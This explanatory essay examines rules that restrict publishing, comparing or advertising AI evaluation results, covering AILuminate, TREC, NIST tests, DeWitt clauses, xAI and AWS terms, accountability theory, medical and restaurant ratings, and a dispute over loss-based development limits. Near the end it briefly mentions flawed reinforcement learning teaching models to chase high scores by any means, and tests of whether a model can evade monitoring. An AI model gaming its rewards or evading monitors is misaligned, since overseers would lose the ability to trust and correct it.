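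MLCommons gives models broad grades, most of them based on a comparison with a reference built from two of the safest small open-weight models. A model is Good if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many harmful answers as the reference. It is Very Good if it gives fewer than that, Fair if it gives between 1.5 and 3 times as many, and Poor if it gives more than 3 times as many. To be graded Excellent, a model must give harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts.

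Suppose the reference gives 240 harmful answers to 12,000 prompts. A model would then be graded Very Good with 12 to 119 harmful answers and Good with 120 to 360. Models with 15 and 110 harmful answers would get the same grade, although the second fails about seven times as often. Models with 115 and 125 would get different grades, although a difference of ten could easily be due to chance. Broad grades hide many meaningless differences, but they also hide some real ones and make a few meaningless ones near the boundaries look real.

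The required retrieval date is useful because MLCommons's results pages can differ. One lists Google's Gemma 2 9b as Very Good and another lists it as Good, although both describe version 1.0 of the English test.

### Models missing from AILuminate

Companies can also stay out of the official results. MLCommons names three models that met its conditions for inclusion but were left out: a preview of xAI's Grok 3, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS, and NVIDIA's Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super. It says the providers either prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit their results, but it doesn't say which provider did which. A prohibition is plausible for Grok, because xAI's *Terms of Service* (2024), dated two months before that preview, forbade business customers from benchmarking its services.

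The opt-out keeps Grok 3 out of the official AILuminate results, and MLCommons' ban on unofficial results bars anyone else from publishing a grade for it. Even an independent researcher who ran all 12,000 practice prompts on the model would not be permitted to report the grade. MLCommons does publish the list of omissions, so readers can at least see that a result is missing.

MLCommons sometimes withholds the names of models it has tested. One set of practice results for Chinese identifies them only by labels such as "SUT 6", for "system under test". Of the 13 models tested without external filters, one was graded Very Good, ten Good and two Fair. The same page names models whose providers opted out, so readers can see which companies declined but not how any particular participant scored. MLCommons also removes names while a benchmark is in development, as it did for a draft test of resistance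 to jailbreaks.

### TREC and NIST's speaker recognition tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs joint evaluations in which universities and companies attempt the same task with the same data. It limits what participants may publish about one another and how they may use the results to sell products.

One of these evaluations is the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which tests systems that search collections of documents. Every organization that takes part or asks for access to the archive of results must sign an agreement. The agreement bans using the results in advertisements or in press releases to organizations with national or international coverage. Marketing literature and websites may mention results if the claims are accurate, identify the measure used and refer to the full proceedings.

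The TREC agreement also limits comparisons between participants, which "may not be made with other named teams for individual tests". Any other formal comparison needs an accepted test of statistical significance, with the outcome published. A company could report, with supporting figures, that its system did significantly better than a standard baseline, but not that it beat a named university's system on this year's question-answering test, even if the difference was significant. The significance test requirement alone would rule out many of the comparison tables in AI developers' announcements.

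The limits exist partly because an entry may not represent a product. TREC accepts that results from teams doing the same task are comparable, but notes that a company may enter a research prototype, or deliberately weaken one part of a system to study another. The scores would then measure the entries fairly but be poor evidence about what customers can buy. Meta's Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena caused the same confusion between entry and product, because it differed from the model Meta released.

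The rules are stricter about names in NIST's speaker recognition evaluation, which tests whether software can tell if a particular person is speaking in a recording. Under NIST's (2024) plan, participants "must not publicly compare their results with other named participants" unless those participants agree in writing. This covers both rankings and differences in score. The charts in NIST's summary report don't include names, and a team may reveal which result is its own but nobody else's.

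So a team could write in a scientific paper that its error cost was 0.30 and that the best anonymous system in NIST's chart achieved 0.25, but it could not name the team behind that system without permission. To publish a complete ranking with names, it would need consent from every other team. If there were ten others and each independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, all ten would agree about 11% of the time. In practice, the teams near the bottom would have the least reason to consent.

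Participants also may not advertise their standing, even if they came first. A federal regulation prohibits advertising that implies NIST's endorsement of a product. Teams that break the evaluation's rules can't enter again until they commit to following them.

NIST goes to unusual lengths to make the results comparable, so poor comparability does not explain these limits. Every team must submit at least one system trained on a fixed collection of speech data, which NIST describes as allowing "uniform cross-system comparisons". Teams must judge each recording without using information from the others, and NIST calculates every score by the same formula. The plan gives no reason for keeping rivals' names out of public comparisons, but TREC's agreement justifies its own limits on the grounds that incomplete or inaccurate publicity could damage participants' reputations and discourage them from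 taking part again.

### Bans by the company under test

Software companies have long tried to stop customers from publishing benchmarks. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published tests in which Oracle's database performed badly. Oracle then added a term to its license that forbade customers to disclose benchmark results without its permission. Other database companies adopted similar terms, which are known in the industry as DeWitt clauses.

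*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025 and found that they varied substantially in strictness. Some AI companies' terms include what amounts to a DeWitt clause. Luma, which makes AI video tools, forbids customers in its *Terms of Service* to "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". A customer could time Luma's service, compare it with a rival and report the result to colleagues, but could not post the same figures on a blog. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has a nearly identical ban in its *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026).

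It is hard to say how common these bans are. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* (2026), a record from a service that monitors companies' terms, dates Luma's terms to May 5, 2026, and reports this type of clause on 281 of 352 platforms. The category is far too broad to count benchmarking bans, since it also includes Tinder's rule against displaying personal contact details and Mailchimp's rule against sending content made in Mailchimp through another service.

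#### From a ban to a duty of secrecy

xAI went further than Luma by forbidding the test itself. Its 2024 terms told business customers not to use any tool to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" its services. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated May 12, kept that wording and warned that violations could lead to immediate termination of the account. A business could therefore break the terms by privately testing Grok against a rival before choosing between them. The same document let xAI use anonymized customer data for its own benchmarking.

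Outsiders have still published scores for Grok, as Epoch AI did when it checked GPQA results. Epoch may have had permission or used the model under different terms, or xAI may not have objected.

SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), which now provides Grok, no longer includes the explicit ban in its *Terms of Service* (2026), dated October 27. But the terms still treat "performance information relating to the Services" as the company's confidential information, even if it isn't marked as such, and this remains an obstacle to publication. xAI's 2024 terms contained both the ban and a similar confidentiality clause.

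It is unclear whether the remaining clause covers a customer's own test results. The general definition of confidential information covers what one party discloses to the other, and SpaceXSI does not disclose a score that the customer worked out alone. The customer also owns the model's answers, from which it calculates the score. But the clause applies to performance information without limiting it to figures from SpaceXSI. The terms exempt information that a customer develops independently, but the customer has to prove that it used nothing confidential, and the terms class the service's own technology as confidential.

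A cautious customer would probably not publish a score. The terms normally cap damages at one year's fees, but the cap doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality, and SpaceXSI could ask a court to block publication. Most of the confidentiality duty lasts for five years after the contract ends, and by then a score for a current model would be of little use.

The acceptable use policy that SpaceXSI (2026) put into effect on August 14 also restricts safety testing. It prohibits jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection. Only members of an official red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) and people with the company's written consent may get around the model's safeguards. An outsider can ask Grok a set of mathematics questions but needs permission to measure its attack success rate. The company can therefore prevent an unfavorable safety result by refusing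 permission before the test is run.

#### Amazon's reciprocal clause

Amazon's cloud business, by contrast, lets customers benchmark its services and publish the results under its service terms of May 11, 2026 (AWS, 2026). Customers who do so must disclose "all information necessary to replicate such Benchmark" and let AWS benchmark their products and publish the results, even if their own terms restrict benchmarking.

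The first condition is stricter than usual practice in AI evaluation. Nearly all the results in the Evaluation Cards audit lacked at least one setting needed to repeat them. A customer who published a score for one of Amazon's models without such a setting would probably be in breach.

The second condition can weaken other companies' bans. Suppose a database company forbids its customers to publish benchmarks, but uses AWS and publishes a comparison in which its own product beats Amazon's. It has then agreed that AWS may publish a test of its product. A blogger on Hacklines, who is not a lawyer, suggests that this might let Amazon publish its own results despite a competitor's DeWitt clause. He or she compares the effect to copyleft, a software license that lets people share modified versions only on the same open terms. However, AWS's clause gives this right only to AWS, so the database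 company's ban would still bind an independent tester.

AWS also allows less disclosure about products that it has not fully released. Customers may use their observations of a preview service only for internal evaluation, and must keep both those observations and the preview's existence confidential. A customer who found a serious weakness before launch could report it to Amazon but not to the public.

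#### The legal status of these bans

The best-known American case on such bans is *People v. Network Associates*. Network Associates sold McAfee antivirus software and a firewall called Gauntlet. Notices on its disks and download page told customers not to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. In 1999 the magazine *Network World* published a comparison of firewalls in which Gauntlet did poorly, and the company demanded a retraction, citing the restriction. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued in 2002. The following year a state trial court ordered the company to stop using the notice.

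The decision was narrower than its reputation suggests. The notice had presented the restrictions as "rules and regulations", and the court found this deceptive because customers might think an outside authority had imposed them. It did not hold that every ban on publishing benchmarks is unlawful. A company that states the ban plainly in its contract, as Luma does, avoids the particular fault the court identified. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow the decision, which came from a New York trial court.

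The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, a federal statute, gives some people broader protection by voiding terms in standard-form contracts that prevent individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments of goods and services. A person who pays for a chatbot and posts their own test results has a good argument that the Act protects them. A company or laboratory that accepted business terms has a much weaker one, because the Act refers to individuals who had no real chance to negotiate. The Act also leaves in place duties to protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which a company with a clause like SpaceXSI's might try to use. It is therefore unclear whether a DeWitt clause in a business contract is enforceable in the United States.

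### Disclaimers and design choices

Some statements look like use restrictions but don't forbid anything. A simple test is whether someone could break the rule by publishing a true statement about the results.

The OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process fails that test. Organizations that join it answer the same questions about how they manage risks. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, this is meant to make their risk measures more transparent and comparable. OECD staff check that an organization is based in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not verify the substance of its answers. The OECD also says that a listing neither endorses an organization's practices nor certifies that it follows the Hiroshima code of conduct.

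On October 2, 2026, the OECD published 31 of these reports, including ones from Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school in Korea. The OECD lists them together without grades. Anyone else may score the reports, rank the organizations by name and advertise the ranking, although the answers to the common questionnaire are unverified and would be a weak basis for it.

Given the disclaimer, a listed company that advertised itself as "OECD-certified" would be making a false claim, and ordinary laws against misleading advertising could apply. The OECD can also remove an organization that gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. But OECD staff don't check the answers, so someone else would normally have to discover the problem.

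Evaluation Cards gives no grades either, by design. It shows readers where settings are missing and where testers' scores disagree, without combining these into an overall mark. This choice limits only what its creators publish, so readers can still make a ranking from the same scores.

AILuminate combines all of these forms. MLCommons includes a disclaimer that a good grade does not mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weakness. As a design choice, it publishes five broad grades instead of exact failure rates, and it prohibits publishing practice results. Its guidelines also require every statement about a result to be clear and correct, so a developer that advertised a "Very Good" model as proven safe would break the rules as well as contradict the disclaimer.

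## Whether such limits help or hinder accountability

A rule against comparing results can prevent accurate rankings as well as false ones, so it can protect companies as well as readers. Whether it helps accountability depends on what accountability requires. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, a person or body to which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The article is about the European Union's institutions, but the definition also fits companies, whose possible forums include courts, auditors and journalists.

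Bovens separates accountability from transparency, because an organization can publish information without anyone in particular examining it. Under his definition of accountability, the organization must face possible consequences, but these can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum judging it. A voluntary system card, however detailed, doesn't meet this definition, because the developer has no duty to publish it, addresses it to nobody in particular and doesn't have to answer questions about it.

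Most use restrictions leave the developer's own explanation alone and limit what other people can do.

| Restriction | Part of accountability it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on advertising a result | Consequences, because a good result brings less reward | TREC |
| Ban on comparing named participants | Judgment, because outsiders can't see who did better | NIST's speaker recognition tests |
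| Ban on testing a product | Questions, because outsiders can't check the developer's claims | xAI's former terms |
| Ban on publishing test results | Consequences, because buyers and journalists never learn of a bad result | Luma's terms |

### The case for limits

Supporters of limits on ranking argue that the limits protect the accuracy of comparisons and keep developers willing to share results. In their view, ranking results from unlike methods produces false rankings, which mislead buyers and reward developers for gaming tests. They also argue that fear of a bad ranking discourages developers from publishing results or taking part in joint tests.

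Comparing scores obtained by different methods can produce false rankings, as when xAI put Grok 3's majority-vote scores next to a rival's single-attempt scores. Claims that go beyond what a test measured can also be false. In 2011, a TREC track tested software that finds relevant documents for lawsuits. According to eDiscovery Daily, OpenText did best on one topic, the University of Waterloo on another and Recommind on a third. The organizers wrote that nobody could use these results to call one system generally better, and they barred a participant for advertising such comparisons. *TREC Document Review Project* (Nelson, 2012) reports that Recommind confirmed it had been asked to leave, but gives the reason as sharing results too early.

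Each of the three topics had a different leader, so a ban on claiming general superiority was reasonable. But this reasoning only supports rules against exaggerating results or comparing unlike ones. It can't justify NIST's ban on naming rivals in its speaker recognition tests, because NIST designs those tests to produce comparable results.

A ban on comparing results from different test conditions would still leave developers with an incentive to game rankings. They gain from gaming an accurate ranking as well as a false one, since training on material similar to the test raises a score even under identical test conditions.

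### Whether limits bring in more participants

TREC justifies its limits partly by the risk that bad publicity would discourage participation. Ellen Voorhees, who managed the conference for NIST, called its model "coopetition", or cooperative competition toward better systems. In a keynote covered in WS-DL's *ACM SIGIR 2020 Non-Trip Report* (2020), she argued that competing may win someone a larger share of the pie, but cooperation enlarges the pie. TREC still ranks the entries on each task, though its organizers insist that nobody can "win".

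Participation in TREC grew from 25 systems at the first conference in 1992 to 56 at the seventh in 1998, and Harman and Voorhees, in *TREC*, later counted more than 100 groups. So the limits did not keep large numbers of people away. It is harder to say whether they attracted anyone, because TREC never ran without them.

Participants had other good reasons to take part in TREC. The largest test collection in common use before TREC held about 12,000 documents, while the first TREC supplied about 750,000, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), which NIST commissioned. Participants could also read one another's papers roughly six months before outsiders. Rowe and colleagues estimated TREC's benefits by asking what would have happened without it. They did not consider a TREC that allowed advertising, so their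 estimate can't isolate the effect of the limits.

Voorhees reports in *Using Challenge Problems to Drive Technology* that search effectiveness doubled in TREC's first six years, and attributes the biggest effect to the test collections, which no single organization could have built as well.

Another NIST program shows that developers will enter a public ranking. The program tests face recognition software and publishes named developers' error rates side by side. Its December 2019 report on demographic differences covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. These companies sell to governments and airports, so a good NIST result is very valuable to them. AI developers have been just as willing to enter Chatbot Arena.

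A simple formula describes the choice a developer faces. Let v be the value of the data and feedback minus the cost of taking part, a the gain from advertising a good rank, and c the loss from a bad one. If the developer expects to rank well with probability p, it should enter a public ranking when

v + pa − (1 − p)c > 0

and an evaluation that hides the ranking when v > 0. Suppose v is 2, and a and c are both 10. A developer with a 70% chance of ranking well expects to gain 6 from the public ranking and 2 from the private one. With a 30% chance, it expects to lose 2 from the public ranking and still gains 2 from the private one. Limits therefore attract developers who expect to do badly. Those are the developers whose results matter most for accountability, but the same limits keep the public from learning which results are theirs.

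Higher participation can also bring in the wrong systems. Murdock (2008), a researcher at Yahoo, thought that companies most likely entered TREC with academic systems rather than the ones in their products. That is fine for TREC, whose purpose is research, but for AI safety, results from many research prototypes would be less useful than results from a few models that people use.

Limits don't guarantee participation either, as the three models missing from AILuminate show.

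Publicity might also affect how carefully companies test. In public comments on AI accountability, the trade group BSA told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, that forcing companies to publish internal assessments would make those assessments less thorough. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) accepts that outside pressure may discourage rigorous self-examination, but concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough. BSA represents companies that would have to publish, so its prediction is weak evidence. But the incentive is plausible, because a company that tests less thoroughly would have fewer embarrassing results to publish. Hiding company names in a ranking would reduce that incentive only if companies expected the names to stay hidden.

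### The case against limits

Under Bovens's definition of accountability, a forum has to pass judgment, and critics of limits can argue that judgment usually needs comparison. A score of 81% on a coding test means little to a buyer who doesn't know whether other models score 50% or 95%. Whether a developer tested its model with reasonable care also depends partly on what other developers managed to do.

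A fixed standard can sometimes replace comparison between developers, as it does under California's law. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is dangerous even if a rival's model is more dangerous. But whoever sets the standard needs to know what is achievable, and comparison shows this. If one company already meets one of STREAM's reporting criteria, others will find it hard to argue that the criterion is impractical.

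Critics also argue that voluntary reporting has no consequences unless people can compare the reports. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Almost all had a model card. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety-related terms on its card. Users apparently did not reward fuller reporting with more downloads.

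The result fits the argument but doesn't prove it. A count of terms is a crude measure, since a card can mention a risk without reporting any test for it. Users may have ignored the cards because they couldn't compare them, or because they cared about price and speed. Better comparisons would help only in the first case. Evaluation results can also have consequences without any ranking, as when OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra triggered the company's own safeguard rules.

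A more serious objection is that the company being judged may control the rule. From August to October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from METR's report. According to METR's summary, reproduced in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but it warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment more than was ideal. One conclusion was that no bottleneck had appeared that would stop the acceleration, but thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

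Anthropic could answer that it would not have given METR unprecedented access to internal data without a right to redact, and that is probably true of this kind of investigation. The same argument is a poor defense of a ban on publishing benchmarks of a public product, because customers already have access to the product and a score reveals how well it works but no trade secrets.

Broad limits restrict critics as well as advertisers. MLCommons' ban on publishing AILuminate practice results applies both to a developer promoting its system and to a researcher warning the public. TREC distinguishes more carefully between uses. It allows discussion of results in scientific publications that state the limits of the tests, but its ban on comparisons with named teams has no exception for science.

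A defender of broad limits could reply that critics have interests too, as Cohere's researchers did when they criticized Chatbot Arena. If critics were exempt from the limits, companies could pay a friendly researcher to publish the comparison they were not allowed to advertise. But readers can check a result, and allow for a conflict of interest that the critic discloses, only if the rules let the result be published.

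### Report cards for heart surgeons

Economists have studied the effects of publishing ratings in other fields. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but no adjustment accounts for everything a surgeon can see in a patient.

Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients, eighty with a 2% risk of death and twenty with a 10% risk, so the expected death rate is 3.6%. If the surgeon turns away ten of the high-risk patients, the expected rate falls to 2.9% without any improvement in skill. Adjusting for risk would remove all of this gain only if the adjustment were perfect.

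In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this behavior in records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards, with changes in states that did not. Surgeons' choice of patients could have skewed the results, so the researchers followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, including those who had no surgery.

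Bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere. Their hospital spending in the year before surgery, a measure of earlier illness, fell by roughly 4% to 5%. Heart attack patients became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a bypass, and the extra operations went mainly to healthier people. Sicker patients benefited from becoming more likely to go to hospitals suited to difficult cases, but overall their outcomes worsened and costs rose. The economists concluded that the report cards had reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

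Other studies are more favorable. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. They found no sign that more patients were leaving the state for surgery. But the death rates they compared covered only people who had the operation, so the rates would have fallen if surgeons had turned away the riskiest patients. Dranove and colleagues' design is better suited to detecting that problem.

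Kolstad (2013) studied how individual surgeons in Pennsylvania responded to public report cards. Surgeons improved about four times as much in response to new information about their performance relative to their peers as they did in response to the report cards' effect on profits. This supports comparison in general, but not necessarily public ranking. A surgeon might respond similarly to a private report that showed everyone else's results without names. Because the report cards were public, the study can't show whether private ones would have worked.

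### Grades in restaurant windows

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades, based on its hygiene inspections, to display at the entrance. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and that customers became more responsive to hygiene. It also compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and estimated that grading had reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

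Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) overturned this finding, which had become one of the best known in favor of public grades. They collected more hospital data and added illnesses that doctors have to report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced grades, and that the later fall in illness was largely the end of that outbreak. The same analysis also showed the same apparent effect in other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading.

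The grades may also have become less informative. Ho (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten American jurisdictions and found serious inconsistency, with some of them giving nearly every restaurant an A. An inspector has a reason to be generous when one point separates an A from a B, because the owner is present and will object to the lower grade.

### What carries over to AI

None of the studies in either field tested a ban on comparison. They compared public ratings with no public ratings, so they show what comparison can do but give only indirect evidence of what a limit would prevent.

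Surgeons gamed the ratings mainly by turning away hard cases, a tactic with no exact equivalent in AI. Every model tested on a common benchmark gets the same questions, so developers can't avoid the hard ones. But a developer that chooses its own benchmarks can leave out the hard ones. Dranove and colleagues dealt with selection in their analysis by counting all patients, including those surgeons would prefer to leave out. Applying the same remedy to AI means using a fixed list of tests and a fixed list of models.

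The data behind the surgical and restaurant ratings were also better than most AI evaluation results, because states collected surgical results from every hospital and government inspectors visited the restaurants. A ranking of self-reported AI scores has neither complete reporting nor independent inspection. If ratings based on compulsory data could harm sick patients or drift toward giving every restaurant an A, a ranking of voluntary results deserves at least as much suspicion.

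Kolstad's finding probably applies in part to AI companies. Their engineers care about what their peers think, and Max Tegmark has said that the AI Safety Index influences discussions inside companies. But a surgeon can often improve by changing their own practice, whereas an engineer who wants more safety testing may need the company to delay a release.

Higher scores are not enough to show that a rating improves safety. After Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades, inspection scores rose, but the evidence that fewer people became ill proved unreliable. AI developers could likewise improve their scores on published safety benchmarks without making their models any safer in use.

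### Rules short of a ban

If the concern is that results are not comparable, labels can address it without suppressing any results. MLPerf's "unverified" label does this for speed tests. NTIA considers disclosure of an audit's scope and method critical for comparison, especially when tests are not standardized. But labels are easy to overlook, as with xAI's Grok 3 chart. They work better when the layout also separates unlike results, for example by putting single-attempt and majority-vote scores in different columns.

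Disclosing that information was withheld can also make secrecy less harmful. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could reveal whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. MLCommons lists the models that providers kept out of AILuminate. Readers still do not get the missing information, but they can tell that the record is incomplete.

Another option is to restrict promoters but not critics. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers under government supervision, does this for mutual fund rankings. Journalists and academics can publish any ranking they like, but a broker's advertisement may use only rankings from an independent organization or ones based on that organization's measurements. The advertisement must state the category, the number of funds in it, the period and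 the criteria. It can't present a fund as the best in its category unless the fund ranked first.

An AI version of such a rule might let a developer advertise a ranking only if an outsider had produced it, and require the developer to state the date, the number of models and the settings. But AI developers also criticize each other's models. When OpenAI tests Claude and reports a weakness, the report may benefit both the public and OpenAI's sales. A rule could restrict claims that a company's own product is better without restricting reports of specific faults in a rival's product. Ordinary advertising law would still apply to misleading reports of faults.

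Common protocols would reduce the need for either measure. NIST's draft AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, published in January 2026, offers voluntary advice on choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. Two developers could follow this advice and still use different scaffolds, so they would also need to agree on a particular setup to make their results comparable. A shared setup would keep differences in method from affecting the gap between two scores, but it would not stop a developer from training on questions similar to the benchmark's or making only a half-hearted attempt to elicit a dangerous ability.

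Someone would have to maintain the setup and check that developers used it. Rubio-Licht (2026), citing CNN, notes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that in September 2026 leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. The discussions grew out of a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body similar to FINRA. Elon Musk suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models.

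FINRA has power because American law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join it, and because it can fine or expel them. An AI body without similar legal backing would depend on the companies it judged, and a company that disliked its results could leave. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing can't change companies' behavior without measurement standards, ways to tell the right people about failed tests, a duty to fix the problems, and a clear division of responsibility. In Bovens's terms, the proposed body would be a forum, but most of Bogen's list concerns consequences.

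### When a self-reported number triggers obligations

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers stop at agreed limits on a single kind of number. The number measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage before it learns to reason at length and act as an assistant. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he reports it as log-perplexity, also called loss. For a test text of N tokens,

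L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | earlier text)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token, e^(−L), rose from 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and that model.

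Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposed that developers commit not to cross a shared limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Whether a company could continue development would then depend on a number it had published voluntarily.

Loss figures are not yet comparable between companies. OpenAI measured its loss on its own internal code, which most outsiders can't obtain. Suppose two models are equally good, but the first developer's test text is harder to predict, so its model has a loss of 0.80 and the second's has 0.70. If both companies agree to stop at 0.70 on their own tests, the second has to stop immediately, while the first can continue until its loss falls by another 0.10. By comparison, OpenAI's total improvement from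 GPT-4 to the model that did so well at mathematics was 0.15.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. A loss of 0.8 per token, with tokens averaging four bytes, equals 0.29 bits per byte. A loss of 0.9 with five-byte tokens equals 0.26, so the model that looks worse per token is better per byte. Microsoft avoided both problems by using OpenAI's test text, with permission, and dividing it into tokens the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, described the MAI-2 Base model's loss of 0.819 as in the same range as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Suleyman's suggestion that other companies may need to report bits per byte and use new test texts.

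Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, mainly because reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI capability index.

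| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Pachocki had acknowledged that loss misses advances in reasoning and is hard to compare across companies, so he wanted to combine it with other measurements. Kaplan's figures show that the limit would have to rely heavily on those other measurements. Kaplan's own suggestions include capability benchmarks run after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, auditors stationed inside companies, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor.

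Kaplan also warned that developers could game a loss limit. A limit would give companies a reason to report a high loss rather than the low one they want on a leaderboard, so they could choose a less predictable test text or shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Reported results may therefore become less reliable once they trigger obligations. The shift to reinforcement learning could also make models more dangerous, because flawed reinforcement learning can teach them to pursue a high score by any available means.

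The dispute also provides some evidence that comparison encourages disclosure. After OpenAI published its curve, outsiders called on Anthropic to do the same. thezvi thought restrictions following Anthropic's stock market listing might prevent this until December 14. Anthropic published ten days before that date, and Kaplan called this "responding in kind". Readers can compare the shapes of the two curves, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that they can't compare the heights, because each company used its own data and units.

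A shared limit would require someone outside the companies to get access to every model before release and measure it on the same hidden text. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the last three models on Anthropic's chart date from August, September and November 2026 and were still unreleased when the chart appeared. A limit on development would apply to models like these first, and outsiders can currently test them only with Anthropic's permission.
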